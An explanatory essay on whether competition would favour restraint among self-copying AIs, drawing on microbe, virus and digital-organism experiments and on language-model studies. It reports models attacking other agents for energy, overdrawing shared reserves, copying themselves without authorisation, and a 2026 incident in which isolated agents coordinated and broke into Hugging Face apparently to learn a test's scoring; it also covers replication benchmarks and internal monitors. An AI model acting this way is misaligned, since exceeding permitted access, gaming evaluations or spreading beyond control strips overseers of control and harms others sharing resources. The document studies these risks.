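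## What experiments show about restraint among competitors

Nobody has built the self-copying machines in these economic models, so nobody can watch them compete. But biologists have run contests between strains of microbes that take food quickly and strains that take it sparingly. Evolving programs have competed for computer memory since about 1990, and since 2024 researchers have put language models in charge of shared fisheries and power supplies. Restraint died out in some of these experiments and lasted in others, and the researchers could often work out why.

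### Fast and wasteful or slow and thrifty

Yeast cells can get energy from sugar in two ways. Respiration, which uses oxygen, yields about 32 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, from each molecule of glucose. Fermentation yields only two, according to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior*, but it lets a cell consume sugar much faster. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, argued from simulations and biochemical data that respiration amounts to cooperation, because it is slower and leaves more sugar for other cells.

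Suppose a fermenting cell makes 2 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose and a respiring cell makes 32, but the fermenting cell consumes glucose 20 times as fast. It makes 40 molecules of ATP in the time the respiring cell makes 32, so it can grow faster. From 100 molecules of glucose, a population of respiring cells would make 3,200 molecules of ATP and a population of fermenting cells only 200. If equal numbers of both share the glucose, the fermenting cells consume about 95 molecules and make about 190 molecules of ATP, while the respiring cells make about 152 from the rest. The fermenting cells make more ATP than the respiring cells, but the mixture makes only about a tenth as much as respiring cells would have made alone.

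*Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* (MacLean and Gudelj, 2006) tested this conflict with two strains that were genetically identical except in how they used glucose. Researchers can make yeast that doesn't ferment by disabling some of the proteins that carry sugar into the cell, as *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect* explains. In some conditions one strain eliminated the other, and in others both persisted.

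The outcome depended on how the environment varied in space and time. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* reports that both strains could persist in seasonal conditions, where sugar is plentiful and then runs short. MacLean and Gudelj explained this with a mathematical model of a cell with only three reactions. They assumed that one intermediate product of sugar breakdown is toxic if it builds up, so a cell that processes sugar too fast harms itself.

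Fermentation also produces alcohol, which can kill competing microbes, but the article on the Crabtree effect finds no direct support for the idea that this, rather than speed, explains fermentation's success. Brewer's yeast has lived for long periods in pure cultures, with no other species to poison, and the article reports no known case of it giving up fermentation there.

Speed and thrift don't always conflict. *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that yeast strains that consumed glucose faster got less growth from it in media with 0.25% and 1% glucose (a correlation of −0.74), but the correlation disappeared when the analysis included a richer medium. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* found no trade-off in 15% glucose either, and suggests that fast and thrifty strains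 seldom compete because they mostly live in different places. Where there is no trade-off, a competitor can be thrifty without being slower. This may often be the case for computers, since a new chip can be both faster and more efficient than the one it replaces.

A group can sometimes do better when some of its members don't cooperate. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so neighbours can absorb the glucose without making the enzyme that releases it. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* found that a population can grow more when some of its cells don't make the enzyme than when all of them do. Cells use glucose less efficiently when it is abundant, so if every cell releases it, the population can waste some.

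### Viruses that travel near or far

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied competition for a living resource, E. coli bacteria. The competitors were variants of T4, a virus that infects the bacteria, multiplies inside them and bursts them. The researchers divided viruses and bacteria among many small wells, and a robot moved samples between wells. Viruses that the team called "rapacious" displaced "prudent" ones when they shared bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses dominated when the robot moved samples only between nearby wells, while rapacious viruses evolved when it could move samples to any well.

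A later study, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, traced the difference to mutations at a single place in the virus's genes. The mutants enter and leave bacteria quickly, but they produce fewer viruses overall because they soon run out of bacteria to infect.

Restraint can lose every direct contest and still spread. Suppose, as an invented example, that each well starts with two viruses, and that prudent and rapacious viruses are equally common overall. Two prudent viruses produce 200 offspring, two rapacious ones produce 120, and a mixed pair produces 90 rapacious offspring and 10 prudent ones.

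| Viruses that start in a mixed well | Offspring per prudent virus | Offspring per rapacious virus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 82 | 66 |
| 50% | 55 | 75 |
| 100% | 10 | 90 |

Random pairing would put half of the viruses in mixed wells, and the rapacious type would spread. If viruses moved only short distances, so that most stayed among their own kind and only a fifth started in mixed wells, the prudent type would spread. The prudent type would also lose its advantage if the wells were completely sealed, because its extra offspring would have nowhere to go.

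*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of work on parasites, calls the same mechanism "self-shading". Virulent parasites that can't travel far soon surround themselves with infected hosts, while milder parasites still have healthy hosts nearby. Most theoretical work therefore predicts that parasites will be milder where their movement is limited.

Limited movement may sometimes favour ruthless exploitation instead of restraint. Leggett, Wild and colleagues point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that a parasite can keep its transmission low through restraint, but also by killing its host so fast that it has little time to spread. The stage of an epidemic matters too. According to *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, experiments with lambda, another virus that infects bacteria,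 favoured virulent strains while uninfected bacteria were abundant and strains that lie dormant in their hosts once infection was common.

A helpful trait that people design can still be lost when its carriers mix with competitors that lack it. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes a virus with an added gene for an enzyme that strips away the protective coat of some bacteria. The modified virus multiplied more than the ordinary virus when the two grew separately, but less when they grew together, because the ordinary virus could use the enzyme without making it.

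### Kinship and the benefits of holding back

Limited movement protects restraint mainly because it keeps relatives together. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps, *b* is the number of extra offspring they have, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Suppose a bacterium that holds back has 2 fewer offspring but leaves enough food for its neighbours to have 6 more. In well-stirred broth, the neighbours are a random sample of the population, so *r* is zero and restraint declines. If half of the neighbours are close descendants of the same restrained ancestor and the rest are a random sample, *r* is one half. Then *r* × *b* is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is greater than 2, so restraint spreads.

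Relatives that live together also compete with each other. If space is short and 4 of the 6 extra offspring only displace other neighbours, the net benefit is 2. Multiplied by a relatedness of 0.5, that benefit is 1, which is less than the cost. For the benefit to exceed the cost, the extra offspring need room to grow or a way to leave.

Similarity between neighbours favours restraint only if they share the restraint itself. MacLean and Gudelj's two strains shared nearly all their genes and still competed. Similarly, a million copies of an AI model might share almost every parameter, but that wouldn't protect the others if one acquired an instruction to take more electricity. An *r* of 1 between exact copies makes restraint likely only if the electricity that one copy saves goes to other restrained copies.

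### When greed harms the greedy

Keeping relatives together doesn't favor restraint unless greed harms them. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr separately varied whether relatives stayed together and whether greed harmed them, using three strains of E. coli. A producer strain makes toxins that kill a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If the resistant strain grew faster, it would displace more producers. With fewer producers to kill them, sensitive bacteria would spread and displace the resistant strain.

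The researchers grew the strains in 96-well plates. Every 12 hours they diluted each well into fresh food and moved some bacteria between wells. At the end they took eight samples of the resistant strain from each population and tested them against the strain's ancestor. The resistant strain was least competitive where all three strains lived together and bacteria moved only between neighbouring wells. It evolved to be significantly more competitive where bacteria could move anywhere and where it lived alone.

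Slow evolution is an unlikely explanation, because the number of cell divisions didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. However, the experiment used only five populations per condition, and the researchers inferred slower growth from poor performance in competition. Their computer simulation supports the result. When they shuffled the wells that held only resistant bacteria, so that fast growers no longer stayed near the harm they had caused, the resistant strain evolved faster growth.

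### Policing inside a body

Members of a group can also stop each other from taking too much. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, list policing or punishment among the mechanisms that prevent such conflicts in social insects. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs laid by other workers, so a worker gains little by reproducing instead of helping the colony.

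Animal bodies police their cells by suppressing tumours. One gene, TP53, makes a protein that can stop a damaged cell from dividing or cause it to destroy itself. People who inherit a faulty copy have a very high risk of cancer, often at a young age. Elephants, which have low cancer rates, have about 20 copies of the gene, while people have one.

Two features of animal life help this policing to evolve. A body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells are almost genetically identical. The descendants of a runaway liver cell normally die with the animal, whereas the genes that restrain such cells pass to its offspring through eggs and sperm. Animals that suppress tumours better are likely to have more offspring, so selection improves the policing over many generations. Selection does less to protect old animals, which have already passed on their genes.

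Tasmanian devils carry a facial cancer whose living cells pass from one devil to another in bites. The tumour has outlived the animal it began in by decades, and has killed most of the devils in many places. Because its cells can move to a new host, they need the current one to survive only until the next bite.

### Selection that ends in ruin

In documented cases, competition usually stops short of destroying the resource. In a review, Rankin and colleagues separate collapse, in which competitors use up the resource completely, from partial tragedies, in which they only make each other worse off. For instance, plants that compete for light grow taller stems and produce less overall than they would if all of them stayed short. Of the many cases the review lists, only two are collapses, and one of those is a theoretical prediction. Collapse may be more common than this count suggests, because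 populations that have destroyed themselves aren't available for study.

Microbes provide the clearest examples. Myxococcus bacteria build a shared structure that releases spores, cells that can survive harsh conditions. Some cheaters put less effort into building the structure and more into making spores. They outcompete the builders until too few remain, and the whole population can die out. In *Evolution of cooperation and conflict in experimental bacterial populations*, Rainey and Rainey found that cooperative groups of bacteria produced defectors that undermined them, even though none had been introduced from outside.

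*Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* presents a mathematical model of microbes with a steady inflow of food. In the model, cooperators can survive indefinitely on their own if they start with enough of the nutrient they process. If a cheater is added, both types eventually die out.

The harm cheaters do to a group may also not appear until conditions worsen. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes yeast cells that release about 99% of the glucose they make from table sugar. Cells that make none, the cheaters, soon outnumber them. The colony can keep growing in good conditions but is less likely to survive in harder ones.

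### Tierra

Digital organisms can evolve in days instead of years. Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990, began with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. A typical run had memory for 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such programs. Tierra gave each program small slices of processor time and introduced random errors. As memory filled up, it deleted mostly the oldest programs, but making mistakes got a program deleted sooner.

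A program in Tierra couldn't overwrite another's memory, but it could run another's instructions, which allowed parasites to evolve. One variant of 45 instructions had lost the code for copying and used its neighbour's instead. Because it was shorter, it could reproduce faster. Such parasites couldn't reproduce without their hosts, so they became rarer when hosts did. Resistant hosts evolved later, as did programs that took over the parasites' processor time.

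Selection in Tierra often favoured programs that used less memory. When every program got equal processor time, shorter ones finished copying sooner, and some independent programs shrank to 22 instructions. When Ray instead allotted time in proportion to length, shorter programs lost this advantage. A population of short programs still filled the available memory because it contained more of them.

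Tierra is good evidence that competition can produce exploitation without foresight, but its programs couldn't acquire a second computer or change how the system allocated time and memory. Ray controlled the total supply of both. An AI outside a controlled experiment might be able to increase its supply, and Tierra doesn't show whether selection would favour AIs that tried.

### Language models that act as if they want to live

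Language models can compete for energy without any evolution. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that gather food on a grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to produce offspring. Each food source supplied 50 units. Agents could share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included the rule that an agent without energy dies, but no instruction to survive.

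To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere, so killing the other agent could only delay death. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The five other models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials.

When one added sentence told the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate didn't change. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression in the original version may reflect genuine survival instincts. A simpler explanation is that the sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing.

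The sample is also small. The percentages and their reported spread are consistent with six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. All but one model always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed a deadly poison zone, compliance fell to 33% for four models, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. Any drive to survive therefore varied widely between models, and instructions could override it.

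Masumori and Ikegami, like Drexler, attribute the behaviour to training on human writing, which makes it imitation. Selection among the agents played no part. The agents could reproduce, but in each run their offspring used the same model and rules, so an attacker had no inherited difference to pass on.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the training of a single model as development, like an animal growing up. Selection happens among whole trained models and their lineages, as developers copy, modify or abandon them. On this view, a model's first aggressive act needs no evolutionary explanation, but selection could make aggressive models more common if they left more successors.

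### Sharing a lake or a battery

Researchers have studied restraint among language models most often with a simulated fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). All but the strongest models of 2024 failed to sustain their resources, and the best survival rate was below 54%.

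Newer models can sometimes show restraint without talking to each other. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), which prompts agents to work out how their roles and tasks overlap, each of five agents independently takes 10 tons of fish, a fifth of the sustainable catch.

An agent that can calculate a sustainable share may still take more. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o-mini calculated the share correctly every time, yet its groups exhausted their shared pool within one or two rounds when one agent, the leader, had more power than the others. The leader could empty the pool even if the followers held back, and across six models, groups collapsed sooner the more the leader took (a correlation of −0.93).

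In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which restraint fails. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) shared an energy reserve that replenished fastest when partly full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity supply running and didn't let the agents communicate.

All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the fastest rate of replenishment. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three overdrew it. In the 20% case, early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, so the agents on average asked for about what they needed and didn't cut back, although the models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. The reserve fell below its most productive level by the fifth to seventh round, which left the same agents short of energy later.

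The researchers calculated that self-interested users would have sustained the electricity reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, so that electricity ten rounds ahead was worth about 60% as much as electricity now. The models behaved more like users who cared much less about the future.

Letting agents make rules helps less when there isn't enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let groups of five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round for 12 rounds. The lake could supply 50 units a round in the abundant version, but in the harshest it eventually supplied only 28, enough for four agents. Rehm tested eight models, five times each in every setting.

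With abundant fish, 21 of 40 groups without laws finished without anyone starving, compared with 30 of 40 groups that could make laws. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, no group without laws avoided starvation, and only one of the 40 that could make laws did. Five of the eight models were smaller, cheaper versions, so the best current models might do better.

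The agents often proposed removing a member to reduce demand, but voted against it. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. A single sentence of framing raised the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. If an AI population's restraint depends this much on wording, a small change to its instructions could eliminate it.

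In the harshest version, giving the group a treasury of 100 units raised successes from 1 of 40 groups to 11 of 40. The treasury was enough to feed one agent for the whole game, so it largely removed the scarcity. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but all of those groups had removed at least one member.

### Selection among instructions

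The fishery experiments have no inheritance, so they can't show which behaviour would spread. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that does include inheritance. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents never learned how payment worked or whether their answers were right.

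In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token (a word or part of a word) of output cost 1 unit. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10%. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread because agents that did not write out their reasoning went bankrupt more slowly.

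The second market selected for restraint in using computing power, since generating fewer tokens requires less of it. It also selected for useless answers, because nobody charged for mistakes. In the first market, where tokens were free, average output rose to 443 tokens, but it also rose to 383 in a comparison without selection. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that free computing power selects for heavier use.

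Selection had little time to act. In the market that charged for tokens, about 49 replacements occurred per run, or 2.4 for each of the 20 places. In the accuracy market, there was less than one per place. According to *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), a population's average can improve just because the worst starting members disappear, even if offspring inherit nothing. The evidence of descent is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, where all the final agents came from a single founder in eight of ten runs. Comparing each agent's score with its parent's would test inheritance directly.

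### Which conditions AIs would share

Restraint lasted among viruses and bacteria when its benefits went mainly to other restrained types. AIs that could copy themselves to any computer on the internet would resemble Kerr's viruses when samples could go to any well. On a shared electricity grid, the power one AI leaves unused is available to every rival. Separate sites with their own power, chips and strict limits on copying would be closer to the wells where restraint lasted. AIs kept apart this way could remain restrained, but only while no greedy type could get in.

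The prudent viruses also benefited because their rapacious rivals ran out of living bacteria. Restrained AIs might lack this advantage, since using all of a solar farm's output today doesn't reduce what it produces tomorrow. An AI that took too much might still damage its own supply by overheating its site or harming the people who maintained it, but this check would weaken as the AI learned to do without those people.

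Policing is easier to reproduce among AIs. A company that controls every machine its AIs run on can shut down the ones that take too much, and enforced agreements could extend this control to several owners. This resembles tumour suppression only while the AIs can't run elsewhere. An AI that can run on somebody else's computers no longer depends on the owners who police it, much as the contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils no longer depends on the animal it began in.

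People can also charge for resources, as in the market that favoured short answers. Charging for electricity would favour AIs that use less of it, if they have to pay their own bills, and checking their work would ensure that those using the least still do useful work. Neither measure would restrain an AI that stole its electricity.

In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, the models preserved the shared reserve when supplies were abundant, but there were never more than four agents. The models stopped holding back when demand exceeded supply, and AIs that could copy themselves whenever supplies allowed would keep increasing demand until it reached that point.

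## How far present AI can copy, redesign and maintain itself

To copy itself whenever supplies allowed, an AI would have to obtain its own files, find computers to run them on, and keep those computers powered and repaired. Today's systems can do some of the copying in tests, and they do a growing share of the work of building their successors. They are still far from supplying their own power, chips or repairs.

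### Copying in tests and outside them

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the skills an AI would need to spread across the internet by itself. Its RepliBench has 20 tests, such as passing the identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

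The institute adds that such models are unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and some use simulated payment processors and cloud providers. Outside the tests, an AI would also have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The best models were good at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access.

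An AI can average 60% success across a series of steps and still rarely complete all of them. Suppose there are four steps, and an AI succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first two and 30% of the time at each of the last two. It would complete all four only about 7% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once, but it may not get ten attempts if a failure alerts someone.

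The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at confirming it. The UK AI Security Institute says that a model that can't complete every task probably can't replicate by itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that completes them all could. Open models could also skip one of the tested skills, obtaining a model's weights, because their weights are already public. The institute estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

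These results are more than a year old, and models have improved quickly since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the length of task AIs can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Spreading across the internet is a long task with many steps, so newer models would probably do better at it. AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions in a 2025 experiment that Müller and colleagues cite, and made unauthorised copies in a 2026 experiment.

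Copying itself once is much easier for an AI than sustaining a population of copies. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that a loss of control would require AIs to combine several abilities over long periods in real-world settings, which the systems of the time could not do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". Only two of the studies covered it, and their findings conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers systems only up to mid-2025.

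Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. Somebody would have to release a self-copying AI to find out whether it could survive on the open internet, so the first convincing evidence of lasting replication might come from an accident.

The institute had also found no models that attempted to replicate spontaneously. That is reassuring about the models it tested, but selection could begin without spontaneous replication. A person could tell an agent to spread, and its copies could inherit the instruction.

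### How much AI contributes to the next AI

Models would vary and pass on their traits even if people did all the work of building them. AI's contribution to that work matters because it changes where the variation comes from.

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output with the best model as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

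An AI can write 80% of the code for the next model without choosing 80% of that model's traits. For example, Claude might write 10,000 lines that speed up training, while a person writes the one line that determines what the new model is rewarded for. The person's line could easily affect the model's behavior more.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a newer measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It didn't reach level 5 in any area the company measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, level 5 would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about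 it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

The index is a prototype. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check the 26%. OpenAI made a similar claim in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities.

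In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor on its own and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people still chose the problem and the scoring method, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

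People may find it harder to keep control as AI agents do more work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only about 50 reach a person.

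People set the rules for selection at Anthropic, but software applies them in nearly every case. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the company's code. In a retrospective test, its review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. But a reviewer built from the same model that wrote the code may miss the same flaws, which could then pass into the next model.

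In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. If that happened, AI would control variation almost completely. People could still choose which versions to run, as they do in Harris's model of self-designing programs, but they would understand those versions less well.

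### What running without people would take

If everybody walked away from a data centre with 100,000 working chips, and 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, about 60,000 would still work after ten years, provided that everything else kept running. But the cooling pumps and power equipment would need repairs long before then, and the power station would need fuel or spare parts.

To make new chips, the machines would need a factory, extremely pure silicon, specialised chemicals and manufacturing equipment that only a few companies can build. These in turn would depend on mines, refineries and transport. The robots doing the work would also wear out and need replacing. Even a system that made 99% of its own parts would still depend on outside suppliers for the rest.

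Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies for self-sufficiency divides into five groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, spare parts, manufacturing |
| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, efficiency, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Identifying objects, detecting heat and chemicals |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Reinforcement learning, evolutionary computing |
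| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Networks, communication between agents, ethics |

Progress may be faster in some of these groups than in others. Yamakawa notes that faster computers speed up research on learning methods but don't speed up physical experiments in the same way. AI could therefore automate much of its own research while still depending on people for physical work such as replacing a pump. Some of the list also seems unnecessary for survival. Three of the five items in the last group concern ethics, including judgement by human ethical standards, and a mine or a power station could run without them.

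The study's timetable is its most doubtful part. Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be with different amounts of human help. In four of five runs, the models rated the task as easier with help. Full human support would shorten the path to several decades, and remote support to just under a century for many of the technologies. But in the fifth run, a repeat with Gemini, the order reversed, and AIs alone in space were rated as having the easiest task. Yamakawa warns against placing much trust in the ratings.

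One argument is that people have something to bargain with while AIs can't sustain themselves, so they might deliberately delay the technologies that would make AIs self-sufficient. But companies also have ordinary reasons to automate mines, factories and repairs, and each such step would bring AI closer to self-maintenance even if nobody intended it.

### Robots that add and replace parts

Engineers have demonstrated a small part of self-maintenance with physical robots. For *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built battery-powered bars with magnetic ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three bars can join into a triangle or a star, which can steer, and six can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), which gets over obstacles by toppling. The tetrahedron picked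 up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a 10-degree slope.

The robot could also replace a part. Each bar detaches from its neighbours when its battery runs low. The researchers triggered this in the walking stick, which fell off and rolled away. The robot then picked up a replacement it had found and carried on.

People supplied nearly everything else. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, in some cases by starting preprogrammed movements. The researchers provided finished bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials, and charged their batteries. They also built a course with a ledge and an obstacle that helped the robot fold itself up. They adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and the first tetrahedron formed on the sixth try after the last adjustment. In a simulation where the bars moved at random, none of 2,000 runs produced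 a tetrahedron.

Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth without physical help from other kinds of machine, but they allow energy and parts to be supplied from outside. Their robots met that definition but did not maintain themselves, because people charged the batteries and made every replacement bar. *Self-Concern Across Scales* similarly distinguishes machines that assemble copies from supplied materials from machines that continually produce their own parts, and finds only the first kind among existing robots.

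*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes plans for a machine that would copy itself on the Moon using lunar material and energy, with 3D printing at the core of the process. Its designers were still trying to build it when they wrote the paper, so the project is evidence of a serious ambition but not of an existing ability.

### Who allocates the electricity and chips

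Energy and matter are already scarce enough that they could limit AI's growth. Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, electricity grid expansion and the capacity of connections between machines among the factors that might hold back progress. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 50,000 megawatts. If that use doubled six times, it would nearly equal the world's present electricity supply. Chips are also a bottleneck because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the majority of the most advanced ones.

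Companies and governments decide who gets these supplies. Companies order the chips and sign the electricity contracts, while governments approve power lines and restrict chip exports. People also decide how to divide computing power within a company. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and about 12% of its computing power for research driven by AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

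An AI can't usually turn spare electricity into more copies of itself. If it uses less electricity, the company running it decides what to do with the saving. Scarcity still affects which AIs multiply, because a company short of chips has to choose which models to run. It will probably favour those that earn more per chip.

This would change if AIs controlled money. The UK institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents make transactions as well as read data. An agent that can pay for things might rent its own servers.

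Suppose a copy of an AI costs $50 a day to run and earns $60. If it spends all its income on running copies, and each new copy earns as much as the first, the population will grow by 20% a day and double in about four days. If each copy earns only $45, the population will shrink by 10% a day, and about 4% of it will remain after a month. So besides copying itself, an AI that has to pay its way must earn or steal more than it costs to run, and keep doing so as its copies compete with each other for customers.

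### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some of its training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

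The agents coordinated on a large scale and got into computers they had no permission to use. Both abilities would help an AI trying to spread. But METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked. The agents could use that information without gaining a lasting supply of electricity, chips or money, so the attack is not evidence of lasting reproduction or resource gain. It may even have slowed the production of successors, since OpenAI responded by pausing training.

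In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and released six, according to Reuters. Such reports would be more useful for judging the risk of evolution if they recorded whether any copies kept running after the company intervened, whether those copies had inherited changes, and who was paying for their computers. A break-in can be serious even if the answers are all reassuring.

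### Where the conditions stand

These ratings are for AI systems as of October 2026. The first three conditions are enough for selection by people, while the others affect whether AIs could compete for energy and matter without people.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIs differ from one another | Met | Developers and users produce many models and versions |
| Later AIs inherit the differences | Met | Weights copy almost exactly, and new models reuse earlier code, data and designs |
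| Some types multiply faster | Met | People copy and develop some models more than others |
| AIs copy themselves without human help | Partly met | Models have done so in experiments, but haven't been shown to sustain a population outside them |
| AIs design their successors | Partly met | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision |
| AIs maintain themselves | Unmet | People supply the power, chips, spare parts and most repairs |
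| Energy and matter are limited | Met | Electricity and chip supplies can't keep pace with unlimited growth |
| AIs turn resources they gain into lasting copies | Unmet | Firms and governments allocate the main supplies, and the Hugging Face attack wasn't evidence of a lasting gain |
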